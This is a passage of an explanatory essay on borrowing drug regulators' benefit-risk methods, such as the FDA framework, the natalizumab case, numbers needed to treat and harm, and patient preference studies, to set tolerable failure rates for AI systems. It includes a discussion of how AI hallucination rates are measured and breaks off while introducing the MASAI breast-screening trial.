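# Using Drug-Style Benefit-Risk Assessment to Set Acceptable Failure Rates for AI

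## What drug regulators decide and what an AI failure rate measures

Drug regulators use benefit-risk assessment to judge a product that will help many of the people who take it and injure some of them. The regulator weighs the product's benefits in a stated use against its harms in that use, accounts for the uncertainty in both, and approves the product if the benefits are larger. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

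AI systems pose a similar problem. They are useful but sometimes wrong, and there is no agreed way to decide how often is too often. One proposal is to use drug regulators' method to set a tolerable failure rate for each use of an AI system. This is the highest rate at which the system still does more good than harm compared with what people would have without it. Judging the proposal requires understanding what a drug regulator decides and what an AI failure rate measures, both of which are easy to get wrong.

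### From the laboratory to the label

A new drug starts with laboratory and animal tests, which answer basic questions about safety, according to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*. Before the company gives the drug to people, it has to file an application. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to look for unreasonable risks to the volunteers, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, a teaching page from the University of Florida.

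Three phases of human trials follow. In phase 1, researchers give a small group of healthy volunteers a very low dose and raise it step by step to find out how much people can tolerate. They also run laboratory tests to see how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes the drug, according to MedShadow's *Inside the FDA Drug Development Process*. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients who have the disease, usually a few hundred at most, and gives the first real indication of whether it works. Phase 3 enrols hundreds or thousands of patients and normally compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. According to Kendall Hunt's pharmacy text *The Prescription Drug Approval Process*, for every 5,000 to 10,000 compounds screened, about 250 reach preclinical testing, five reach human trials and one is approved. The whole process can take 15 to 20 years and costs more than $1 billion.

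FDA reviewers then go through the data and approve the drug or refuse it. Approval covers only a named use in a named group of patients, which regulators call an indication. The label gives the indication, the dose, the warnings and the situations in which nobody should take the drug.

The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approval, because a trial of 3,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects one patient in 20,000. If a new harm emerges, the agency can change the label, require further studies, restrict who may get the drug or, as a last resort, withdraw its approval. Sometimes the manufacturer takes the drug off the market before the agency does.

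### What "safe" means

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guidance document for companies, states that all drugs can have adverse effects and that a company therefore demonstrates a drug's safety by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. Effectiveness is a separate requirement with its own standard of proof ("substantial evidence"), so a sugar pill would fail even though it harms almost nobody.

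Under this definition, a drug is safe or unsafe for a particular use, under the conditions on its label. A hypothetical drug that causes fatal liver failure in one patient in 1,000 would easily count as safe in the legal sense for patients with an aggressive cancer if it prevented 100 deaths per 1,000 patients. If 1,000 people took the same drug for hay fever, it would still kill one of them but only relieve the others' symptoms, and no regulator would call it safe for that use. The FDA says it may accept greater risk where patients have no other treatment, and is likely to accept less where gentler treatments exist or where the product is a preventive medicine for people who may be healthy.

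Regulators also weigh a drug's benefits and risks across a population. The FDA acknowledges that it may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly choose, if serious harms would outweigh the benefits across the whole intended group. One alternative to refusal is to identify the subgroup that benefits most or faces the least risk, and approve the drug only for them.

The guidance describes "an informed judgment" made case by case, which FDA staff organise with a standard table of evidence. It contains no formula and no threshold above which a side effect becomes too common, so it provides no ready-made number to apply to chatbots.

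### Medical AI falls under device law

These rules do not govern medical AI. The 2023 guidance expressly excludes products that meet the legal definition of a device. US law generally treats software as a device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, as with a program that detects strokes on brain scans. There are some exceptions for tools that only support a clinician's own reasoning. The FDA does not regulate a program that drafts contracts, because it is neither a device nor a drug.

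Drug and device regulation are related. The FDA's *For Patients* pages describe drug and device development as the same five basic steps, with differences within each step. Device law also requires the agency to weigh probable benefit to health against probable risk of injury. Those differences within the steps are large, though. Device law sorts products into three classes by risk, and only the riskiest class normally needs a full approval application. Most AI devices have reached the US market by an easier route, in which the company shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

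Researchers in the field tend to ask for more than that. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026) set out a life cycle for AI medical devices that looks much like a drug's, with randomised trials before launch and surveillance studies for as long as the product is in use.

Device law already covers some AI, but the main reason to borrow from drug law is that drug regulators have to decide whether a product is good enough despite a known harm. Substantial equivalence, the test used in device law, establishes only that a new product is about as good as an old one, not whether the old one was good enough.

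### Errors and harms

A failure rate is the number of failures of a defined kind divided by a stated number of occasions. Whoever reports one chooses what counts as a failure and what counts as an occasion, and published AI figures often leave one of these vague.

The main choice for the numerator of a failure rate is whether to count errors or harms. An error is a wrong output, and a harm is something bad that happens to someone because of it. For example, a hospital assistant might answer 1,000 questions about doses and get 20 wrong. If a pharmacist catches 15 of those errors and one of the remaining five injures a patient, the error rate is 2% and the harm rate is 0.1%. If parents used the same assistant at home and caught only five of the 20 errors, 15 would get through. If one in five of those again caused an injury, there would be three injuries, so the harm rate would triple to 0.3%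 while the error rate stayed at 2%.

Drug trials record what happens to people, so a phase 3 finding of liver failure in one patient in 1,000 is a rate of harm. Most AI tests count wrong outputs on a set of questions, and nobody acts on the answers. To weigh benefit against risk, an assessor therefore also has to estimate how often people in the real setting would notice an error in time and how bad the result would be if they did not.

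### The choice of denominator

The bottom half of the fraction can change a figure out of recognition. Take an assistant that gets 1% of its answers wrong, and users who each ask it 20 questions a week. If errors fall at random:

| Occasion counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| One answer | 1% of answers are wrong |
| One user for one week | 18% of users get at least one wrong answer |
| One user for one year | Practically every user gets at least one, and about ten on average |
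| A million users for one week | About 200,000 wrong answers |

All four lines describe the same product. If errors cluster on certain topics or users, fewer people encounter an error, but those who do encounter more of them. The rate per answer is relevant for a single high-stakes question. A parent who consults a tool daily about a child's asthma needs to know something closer to the rate per user per year, which is also closer to how drug safety researchers count events per patient-year.

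The choice of denominator can even reverse which of two models looks more reliable. OpenAI published error rates on real ChatGPT traffic for models it was running in 2025. Its o3 model did very slightly better than GPT-4o per claim, with 12.7% of claims incorrect against 12.9%. But o3 did worse per response, with 22.0% of its responses containing at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The numerator also changed, because the count by response included only major errors.

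### What a 59% "hallucination rate" counts

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that asks factual questions across fields such as law, health and engineering. The benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), measures what a model knows separately from how it behaves when it does not know. In November 2026, the firm reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting. It would be a serious mistake to read this as meaning that the model was wrong more than half the time.

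Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or a refusal on the remaining questions.

The firm also publishes each model's accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions) and a net score, which is in effect the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Any two of these figures are enough to calculate the rest. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly. It failed to answer 21 in 100 correctly, and 12 out of 21 gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. The table does the same for other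 leading models, also using results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated, and the last column ignores partial answers.

| Model (effort setting) | Correct, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of all questions | Wrong, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | ≈57 | ≈12 | ≈13 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | ≈65–79 | 59 | ≈12–21 | ≈14–24 |
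| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65 | 50 | ≈17 | ≈21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11 | ≈5 | ≈7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≈48 | 4 | ≈2 | ≈4 |

(The range for Astra follows from its place in the accuracy ranking, below Fable 5.2 and above everything else.)

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer chances to be wrong. Someone choosing between them by hallucination rate would pick the model that gives more wrong answers. The two Gemini models are wrong less often by every measure, but partly because they leave many questions unanswered, about half in Argon's case.

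Even professional AI writers can misread the fraction. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI, defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% rate. Those cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

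None of these percentages is the rate a person would encounter in ordinary use. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, so the remaining set is hard by design and earlier figures are not comparable with later ones. Rates with the same name can also measure different things. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 51%. OpenAI's launch post for that model listed a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% in early versions and, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), 2% a few hours later. A law requiring a hallucination rate below 5% would have no clear meaning unless it specified the questions and the denominator.

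### The argument in premises

With those terms fixed, the case for borrowing from drug regulation comes down to this:

1. Every useful AI system fails sometimes.
2. How much failure is tolerable depends on the use.
3. Drug regulators have working methods for judging, use by use, whether a product that harms some people does enough good to justify it.
4. Those methods carry over to AI.
5. So regulators, buyers and developers can use them to set a defensible failure rate for each use of an AI system.

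The claim that useful systems fail is very well supported. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from OpenAI, shows that the basic training of a language model would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. It also notes a trivial exception, a model that always outputs "I don't know". That model has a failure rate of zero but, like a sugar pill, provides no benefit. Benefits and errors also tend to rise together among real models. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon gets ten more questions in 100 right than Argon does, but it also gets more wrong.

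The same test results show that tolerance for failure depends on the use, just as tolerance for a drug's risks differs between cancer and hay fever. The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, which puts Fable 5.2 first with 67, ahead of Carbon with 54 and Argon with 46. That weighting might be fair for a pub quiz. But for someone looking up drug interactions, a wrong answer might do five times as much harm as a right answer does good. With that weighting, Fable's score falls to about 19, Carbon's to 35 and Argon's to 38, which reverses the ranking.

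Drug regulators' benefit-risk methods produce a reasoned judgement about one product, and getting from that judgement to an acceptable failure rate takes further work. It is doubtful that the methods carry over to AI, because they were developed for products with a short list of uses, tested by counting harms in people. Many AI models have no such list, and their tests count errors, some of which no one will ever notice.

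### The method and the veto

Drug approval combines a method for judging whether a product does enough good in a given use with a legal power to keep the product off the market until the regulator is satisfied. The method can be used without the power. Political proposals for an "FDA for AI" are mostly about the power, and whether it would suit AI depends on separate conditions, such as whether tests before release can reveal the important dangers.

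Benefit-risk assessment can be used without the power to block a product. A hospital could use it to decide how many missed fractures to accept from a scan-reading program, an insurer could use it to price coverage, and a developer could use it to choose which uses to disable. A legislature could also create an agency with a veto over new models and have it apply a test that doesn't weigh benefits, such as a cap on capability.

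American drug law already partly separates the power to refuse a drug from the method for weighing its benefits and risks. The power comes from statute, while the FDA's 2023 guidance on the method is not binding, even on the FDA. When Congress told the agency in 2012 to adopt a structured framework for the weighing, it added that this did not change the criteria for approval.

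## How regulators weigh a drug's benefits against its risks

The framework that Congress ordered in 2012 is a table with four rows: analysis of condition, current treatment options, benefit, and risk and risk management. The FDA's templates for reviewing new drugs have included it since 2015. In each row, reviewers describe the evidence and its uncertainties, and beside them give their conclusions and reasons. At the bottom, they state overall whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

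### The four rows

In the analysis of condition, reviewers describe who gets the illness, how it progresses, how it affects daily life and how often it kills. If the disease is rare, researchers may not know how patients fare without treatment. Reviewers record this as an uncertainty because it is then harder to tell whether the drug caused an improvement.

Reviewers compare a new drug with current treatment options, which are what patients would have without it. These options include approved drugs, drugs that doctors prescribe outside their approved uses, and other treatments such as surgery. Reviewers note how well each one works, what harm it does and which patients it does not help.

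The trial results go in the benefit row. Reviewers give the size of the effect with its margin of error, and judge whether the trial measured something that matters to patients. A drug that improves a blood test result does not necessarily help anyone live longer. Reviewers also look at how the benefit varies among patients, since the average can be modest even when a few patients improve enormously. They ask whether the trial left out older or sicker people who will take the drug once it is on sale.

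For each risk, reviewers consider how severe and how common the harm is, whether it is reversible, whether doctors can predict it or catch it early, and how certain it is that the drug caused it. They also consider what the agency could do about the risk, from a warning on the label to restricted access, and how likely that is to work. Under the FDA's guidance, a precaution that has not been tested in a trial counts as an uncertainty.

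The overall conclusion also depends on when the benefits and harms occur and which patients experience them. A harm may come within weeks and the benefit only after years. The patients most likely to be harmed may also be the most likely to benefit. It helps if patients can tell early whether the drug is working, because those who don't benefit can stop taking it and avoid further risk. Patients can tell within days whether a painkiller works, but they may never know whether a drug meant to prevent strokes has helped them.

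### Why tolerance for risk varies

The FDA tolerates less risk in a preventive medicine than in a treatment for a grave illness, largely because fewer of the people who take a preventive medicine can benefit from it. Suppose a drug seriously injures one in every 1,000 people who take it. If 1,000 people with a disease take it and half of them recover because of it, there are 500 recoveries for one injury. Now suppose 1,000 healthy people take it to avoid the disease, which ten of them would otherwise have developed. If it again works in half of those ten, it prevents five cases for one injury. The other 990 people risked injury to avoid a disease they would not have developed anyway.

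The comparator matters in the same way. If an older drug already cures 450 of the 500, the new one adds only 50 recoveries, and regulators have to weigh its single injury against those 50.

*Benefit-risk balance for medicinal products* (2025) uses the extreme case of thalidomide as an example. The report comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose working group included regulators, drug companies and academics. Thalidomide causes severe limb malformations in the foetus if a woman takes it during pregnancy. It later returned to the market as a treatment for multiple myeloma, a life-threatening cancer, with a strict programme to prevent pregnancy among patients. The drug was as harmful to a foetus as before, but the disease was far worse than the conditions it was first sold for, and doctors had a way to keep it from pregnant women.

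Regulators' tolerance for uncertainty also varies. The FDA may accept smaller trials for a serious rare disease, which has too few patients for large ones. It is unlikely to accept as much uncertainty about a drug for a mild condition that other drugs already treat. In both cases, the company must still meet the standard of proof for effectiveness.

### BRAT, PrOACT-URL and CIOMS

The FDA's table lists what reviewers should consider. Unlike two other well-known frameworks, it has no separate step for deciding how much each outcome matters.

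BRAT, named after the Benefit-Risk Action Team that developed it for the American drug industry, has six steps. Users define the decision, choose the outcomes, find the data, adjust the list of outcomes to fit the data, assess how much each outcome matters, and display the results. It mainly adds the value tree, a diagram that branches into benefits and risks and then into the specific outcomes that measure them. Drawing the tree before the results arrive makes it harder to drop an inconvenient side effect later.

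PrOACT-URL is a general decision-making method that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has applied to drugs. Its name is an acronym for its eight steps, which include considering the decision maker's attitude to risk and checking for consistency with similar past decisions.

In practice the two differ little. IMI PROTECT's *What are the key messages?*, which gives the lessons of a European research project that tried out the methods on real drugs, calls them "essentially the same". One difference is that BRAT allows users to put numerical values on how much they care about each outcome, while PrOACT-URL more explicitly requires it, according to IMI PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?*

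The 2025 CIOMS framework combines the common parts of the older frameworks. It recommends that a company start its assessment early in development and keep updating it for as long as the drug is on sale. Under the framework, further calculations are unnecessary if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or the reverse, but they may help if the balance is close or very uncertain, provided that the data and method are good enough.

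Like the FDA's guidance, these frameworks set no numerical limit on harm. In 1998, an earlier CIOMS working group wrote that there were "no accepted general methods" for deriving a benefit-risk ratio, and that evaluation was usually informal and unavoidably subjective. There are more quantitative methods now. One of the best known is multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), in which analysts score each outcome, multiply the score by a weight for its importance and add up the results. But in 2025, CIOMS reported that few such methods were in wide or systematic use. It treats them as optional and describes the final decision as "a judgement call". The FDA also holds that calculations may inform its decision but don't determine it. Drug regulators seldom state the rate of harm at which they would have rejected a drug they approved, and the proposal for AI needs that figure.

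### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, shows how the rows work together when a grave harm appears after approval. It is a monthly infusion for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on one year of trial data. Patients then had only two other kinds of drug to choose from. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk*, a presentation by a senior FDA official (Temple, 2014), reports that natalizumab reduced relapses by about 68% compared with placebo. The drug also had a strong effect on disability.

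In February 2005, the agency received two reports of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables the patient. Most people carry the virus that causes it, but it normally harms only those with weak immune systems. Both patients had taken natalizumab for more than two years, together with interferon, another MS drug. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, stopped selling the drug and suspended all its trials.

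The company then reviewed the patients from its trials. It found no further cases among 1,869 people with MS, but found one in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. That made three cases in about 3,000 patients, or about one per 1,000. Because the rate is based on only three cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 3 per 1,000. Few patients had taken the drug for longer than two years, so nobody knew whether the risk would rise with longer use.

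In March 2006, an FDA advisory committee heard from patients who knew that the drug might kill them and strongly wanted it back. The committee unanimously backed its return. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, sales resumed that June under these conditions:

- Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it.
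- Patients had to take it without other drugs that act on the immune system, and it was meant for those whom other MS treatments had failed or harmed.
- Each patient had a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell PML from MS, and check-ups after three months, six months and every six months from then on.

The company also had to follow 5,000 patients for five years. By the time the drug returned, two-year data had confirmed its benefit, and the review had ruled out the possibility of many hidden cases. The agency acknowledged that it still didn't know the long-term risk, but it let the drug back on the market because the disease was serious, there were few alternatives, and the restrictions offered a chance of catching PML early.

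Some of the precautions rested on guesswork. All the early MS patients who developed PML had also taken interferon, so it was reasonable to hope that natalizumab alone would be safer. But in 2008 two more patients developed PML, and Temple noted that both had been taking natalizumab alone. The measured risk also rose as more people stayed on the drug for longer. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) reported an analysis by Biogen and a statistics company, in which the US rate rose from about 0.3 cases per 1,000 patients in 2009 to 2.2 per 1,000 in 2015, then levelled off until 2023. The long-run rate was about twice the 2006 estimate, but still within the uncertainty range of that estimate, which was based on three cases.

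Meanwhile, doctors had identified three factors that raise the risk: antibodies that show past infection with the virus, more than two years of treatment, and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. In *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) estimated about 11 cases per 1,000 among patients with all three who had been on the drug for 25 to 48 months. Among patients without the antibodies, they estimated at most 0.09 per 1,000, less than a hundredth of that rate.

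The current American label, Biogen's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, gives these estimates for patients who have the antibodies:

| Time on natalizumab | PML per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressant | PML per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Below 1 | 1 |
| 25–48 months | 2 | 6 |
| 49–72 months | 4 | 7 |
| 73–96 months | 2 | 6 |

For patients without the antibodies, the label's estimate is 0.1 per 1,000. The overall average of about 2 per 1,000 is therefore a poor guide for most individual patients. A doctor can now offer the drug to someone at very low risk, and consider it much more carefully for someone who carries the virus and has already taken the drug for two years. Sorting patients by risk may also have reduced the number of cases. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France*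 found that incidence in France had fallen since 2013, possibly because of antibody tests.

The alternatives to natalizumab also changed. By 2014, three fairly well-tolerated oral MS drugs were available, and Temple expected fewer people to need to take the risk of natalizumab. A drug's benefit-risk balance can worsen for some patients when a better alternative becomes available, even if the drug itself hasn't changed.

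### The natalizumab decision in numbers

The FDA and its advisers reached their decision by discussion. IMI PROTECT later tried to reconstruct the problem with numbers, using data from the time of the European regulators' re-evaluation. It calculated that for every 1,000 patients treated for two years, natalizumab would lead to 260 fewer patients with a relapse than placebo, 120 fewer whose disability progressed, and about two more with PML. Patient representatives gave a case of PML ten times the weight of a progression in disability, so the additional PML cases count as much as about 20 progressions, compared with the 120 that the drug prevents.

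IMI PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* also calculated how much weight PML would need to justify taking the drug off the market if its only benefit were slowing disability. That weight was about six times what the patients' representatives had chosen. Even with that weight and double the rate of PML, the full calculation favoured natalizumab, because that calculation also counted relapses.

The withdrawal may still have been justified. The calculation uses a rate of PML that nobody knew in February 2005, when a sudden cluster of cases might have been the start of something much worse. It also stops at two years, about when the risk begins to rise. The IMI PROTECT researchers listed the fixed period as a limitation, and warned that splitting a decision into weighted parts can give a rare but very serious harm less importance than experts give it when they weigh everything at once.

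### The table for a chest-pain chatbot

The FDA's framework can be tried on an AI system. Suppose a company offers a chatbot that asks adults with chest pain about their symptoms and advises either emergency care or an ordinary appointment. Doctors test it on 1,000 written cases, of which 100 need emergency care. It advises emergency care in 96 of those 100 cases and misses four. It also advises emergency care needlessly in 180 of the other 900. These figures are invented, but a developer could collect real ones without much difficulty.

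The table below splits evidence and uncertainties into separate columns to show where the gaps are.

| Row | Evidence | Uncertainties | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Chest pain is common and usually has a less dangerous cause, but it can mean a heart attack, where delay can kill | How many of the people who would ask a chatbot are having an emergency | For a minority, fast treatment is vital |
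| Current options | Ambulance services, nurse phone lines, family doctors, web searches | What these users would have done without the chatbot | None possible yet |
| Benefit | Recognised 96 of 100 emergencies in written cases | Whether real users describe their symptoms as clearly, and whether they follow the advice | Sorts written cases well; no proof that it gets more people treated in time |
| Risk and risk management | Missed 4 of 100 emergencies; sent 180 of 900 others to hospital needlessly | Whether missed patients seek help before it is too late; whether misses cluster in people with unusual symptoms; whether warnings work | Serious harm is possible; its rate is unknown |
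| Overall | | | Depends mainly on what users would otherwise do |

Medical research can fill most of the row on the condition, and the company's own test supplies the error counts. The biggest gap is the comparator, which is what users would have done without the chatbot. If 100 users are having a real emergency and all follow the chatbot's advice, a 4% miss rate means that four will stay at home. If 20 would have stayed at home without it, the chatbot has got 16 more people to hospital. But if only two would have stayed at home, because most people with bad chest pain call an ambulance anyway, the chatbot has kept two more people away from treatment. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so even when a company reports it honestly, a buyer can't tell from it whether the product saves lives or causes deaths.

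Finding out would require following real users, or offering the chatbot to some callers of a nurse phone line and not to others. Until someone does that, analysts can model the outcome under different assumptions. The FDA suggests a similar approach for diagnostic products, where the harm of a missed diagnosis depends on what happens outside the trial.

The row on risk management can include measures that have not been shown to work. The company might add a notice that the chatbot is no substitute for a doctor, or a rule that certain symptoms always lead to emergency advice. Testers can easily check the rule by entering those symptoms and seeing how the chatbot responds. But the notice only works if frightened people read it and act on it, so by the FDA's standard it belongs with the uncertainties until someone has tested it.

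The experience with natalizumab is also a reason to check which patients make up the 4%. Heart attacks don't always cause crushing chest pain, and women, older people and people with diabetes are more likely to have other symptoms. If all four misses came from those groups, the chatbot might be dangerous for them even if it is very safe for other users.

Even with perfect data, somebody would still have to decide how many needless trips to hospital are worth accepting to avoid one missed heart attack. Testing the chatbot cannot settle this, but researchers can ask people what trade-off they would accept, much as they ask patients for the maximum risk they would accept from a drug.

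### Whether the table only dresses up intuition

The framework has no rule for turning the rows of this table into a verdict, so a reviewer set on a particular conclusion could fill in every row and still reach it. The FDA itself calls the result a "qualitative, subjective judgment". Decision makers have sometimes found this insufficient. When IMI PROTECT applied both BRAT and PrOACT-URL to the drug efalizumab, its *What are the key messages?* for that case reported that the qualitative analysis wasn't enough for a justifiable decision.

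The objection is right that the assessments still rely on judgement, but a judgement is easier to challenge when it is written down. According to FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making*, the assessments record the evidence, uncertainties and reasoning behind a decision and help to communicate them to outsiders. Outsiders can then find the step they disagree with.

A cardiologist might want to ban the chest-pain chatbot while a health-service manager wants to approve it. Without the table, they would probably argue about whether a 4% miss rate is too high and fail to agree. Once they fill it in, they may find that they agree about the test results and about how bad a missed heart attack is, but disagree about what these users would have done without the chatbot. The cardiologist thinks nearly all of them would have called an ambulance, while the manager thinks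 many would have gone to bed and hoped for the best. A study of real users could settle that factual disagreement.

The cardiologist and the manager might instead agree on what users would do, but disagree about how many needless hospital visits they would accept to avoid one missed heart attack. This is closer to what happened with natalizumab, where patients and regulators at first saw the risk of PML very differently. More data on the chatbot wouldn't resolve this disagreement, but the two would at least know they were arguing about values, and could ask the people who would be using it.

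## Turning the weighing into a number for one use of AI

Reviewers using the FDA's table must still judge how much benefit makes up for a given amount of harm. Researchers who test drugs and medical devices have methods for putting parts of that judgement into numbers, and these can be used to set a tolerable failure rate. The simplest compares the number of people helped by a treatment to the number harmed.

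### Number needed to treat and number needed to harm

The number needed to treat is how many people have to receive a treatment, instead of the comparator, for one more of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the difference between the shares of patients who benefit in the two groups. Over two years, 260 fewer patients in every 1,000 had a relapse with natalizumab than with placebo, so the number needed to treat was 1 ÷ 0.26, or about four. The number needed to harm is calculated the same way for side effects. Natalizumab led to about two additional cases of PML per 1,000 patients, so its number needed to harm for that infection was about 500.

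These two numbers don't account for how bad a relapse or a brain infection is. If one case of the harm is as bad as ten cases of the benefit are good, the treatment's benefit outweighs its harm only when the number needed to harm is more than ten times the number needed to treat. The same comparison can be used to set a limit on harm. For every 1,000 patients, natalizumab prevented 120 progressions in disability. If a case of PML counts as much as ten progressions, that benefit would have justified up to 12 cases of PML per 1,000 patients, even if the drug did nothing about relapses. The FDA never stated such a limit, but one follows from the trial results and the patients' weighting.

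Researchers have also calculated the number needed to treat for an AI system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. About half the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red light. After a red light, the clinician had to read the warning before continuing. Independent doctors who checked the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The number needed to treat was about 18 visits per diagnostic error prevented and about 14 per treatment error prevented.

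The effect on patients was much less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. If it were real, the tool would have to be used in 200 visits for one more patient to feel better. Many of the errors may have made no difference to patients' recovery, or phone calls may be too crude to detect the difference. The clinics' safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, so there was no number needed to harm to compare with these figures. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, so two of the three employers had an interest in a good result.

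### Maximum acceptable risk

The weight of ten for PML came from a few patient representatives. To get weights from a larger group, researchers can run a discrete choice experiment. They show people a series of pairs of imaginary products that differ in several features and ask which product in each pair they would choose. They then use a statistical model to estimate the weight of each feature from these choices.

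*Patients at the Center of Regulatory Decisions* (González, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) describes such an experiment on weight-loss devices, which the FDA's device centre helped to run. The participants were 540 American adults who had, or had once had, a body mass index of at least 30, the usual threshold for obesity. The imaginary devices differed in their effectiveness, their risks, whether they required surgery and how much they restricted the user's diet. The researchers chose combinations that let them separate the influence of each feature, and their model allowed for people with different preferences. They also checked that the answers changed when the size of a risk changed, because people often respond to a small risk of death in much the same way whatever the figure.

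Dividing the model's score for a benefit by the points it subtracts per unit of risk gives the maximum acceptable risk. Suppose a certain weight loss scores 6 points and every additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death subtracts 2 (invented figures). People would then accept a risk of up to 3 in 10,000 for that weight loss. In the actual results, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death only for a loss of about 10% of body weight lasting five years. The researchers put the model into a spreadsheet so that FDA staff could enter a real device's features and see how much weight loss would justify its risks.

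The survey soon played a part in the FDA's January 2015 approval of the Maestro, an implant that blocks signals in the nerve between the stomach and the brain. According to Innolitics' *Maestro Rechargeable System*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence, the trial compared 162 people assigned to the working device with 77 assigned to a sham. The company had aimed to show that the device group would lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the sham group. The difference was 8.5 points (24.4% against 15.9%), and the device also missed its other effectiveness target. It did meet its safety target. Serious adverse events linked to the device or its implantation affected 3.7% of patients, below the 15% limit.

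Drug Discovery and Development reported that the FDA also considered the survey, which showed that some patients would accept the risks of such a device for the weight loss it was likely to provide. RTI International, whose health research unit ran the survey with the FDA, said this was the first time a patient preference study had influenced the approval of a new device.

The acceptable risk depends on how much of the weight loss an assessor credits to the device. For a patient with the trial's average body mass index, the loss works out to about 9.5% of total body weight in the device group and about 6% in the sham group. Both groups also had diet and exercise sessions. An assessor who credits the device with the whole 9.5% would accept a much higher risk than one who credits it only with the difference between the groups, about 3 percentage points.

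Few companies have followed this example. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports that by 2020 preference data had figured in only five completed FDA decisions on devices, partly because companies were unsure how to design a suitable study. In *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018) applied the method to epilepsy drugs, combining patients' preference weights with trial results to rank the drugs by their overall value to patients.

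No regulator appears to have used a choice experiment to set an error limit for an AI system, but designing one would not be hard. For the chest-pain chatbot, respondents could choose between services that differ in waiting time, the chance of missing an emergency and the chance of sending someone to hospital needlessly. Suppose they accepted 50 needless trips to avoid one missed emergency, and one more missed emergency in every 100 in return for an immediate answer at any hour. These figures are invented, but an assessor needs figures like them to set a limit. Researchers could also tell half the respondents that the service was a nurse and half that it was a computer, to find out whether people tolerate the same mistake less from a machine.

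### Non-inferiority margins and the MASAI trial

A new treatment sometimes has an advantage unrelated to how well it works, such as being cheaper or easier to take. Its developers may then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether it is at most slightly worse than the existing treatment. Researchers have to set the largest acceptable difference, called the non-inferiority margin, before the trial starts.

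For drugs, statisticians usually begin with evidence on how much better the existing treatment is than a placebo. Suppose earlier trials show that an antibiotic given by injection cures at least 20 more patients in 100 than a placebo (another invented figure). A new drug that cured 20 fewer than the antibiotic might be no better than a placebo, so the margin has to be less than 20. Doctors next decide how much of the old drug's benefit patients could reasonably give up to take tablets instead. If they decide on half, the margin is 10 in 100. The new drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within the margin, so a small trial with a wide interval will usually fail.

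The MASAI trial in Sweden applied this design to AI in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software sorted scans by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these were overlooked by a reader, and others grew after the scan.

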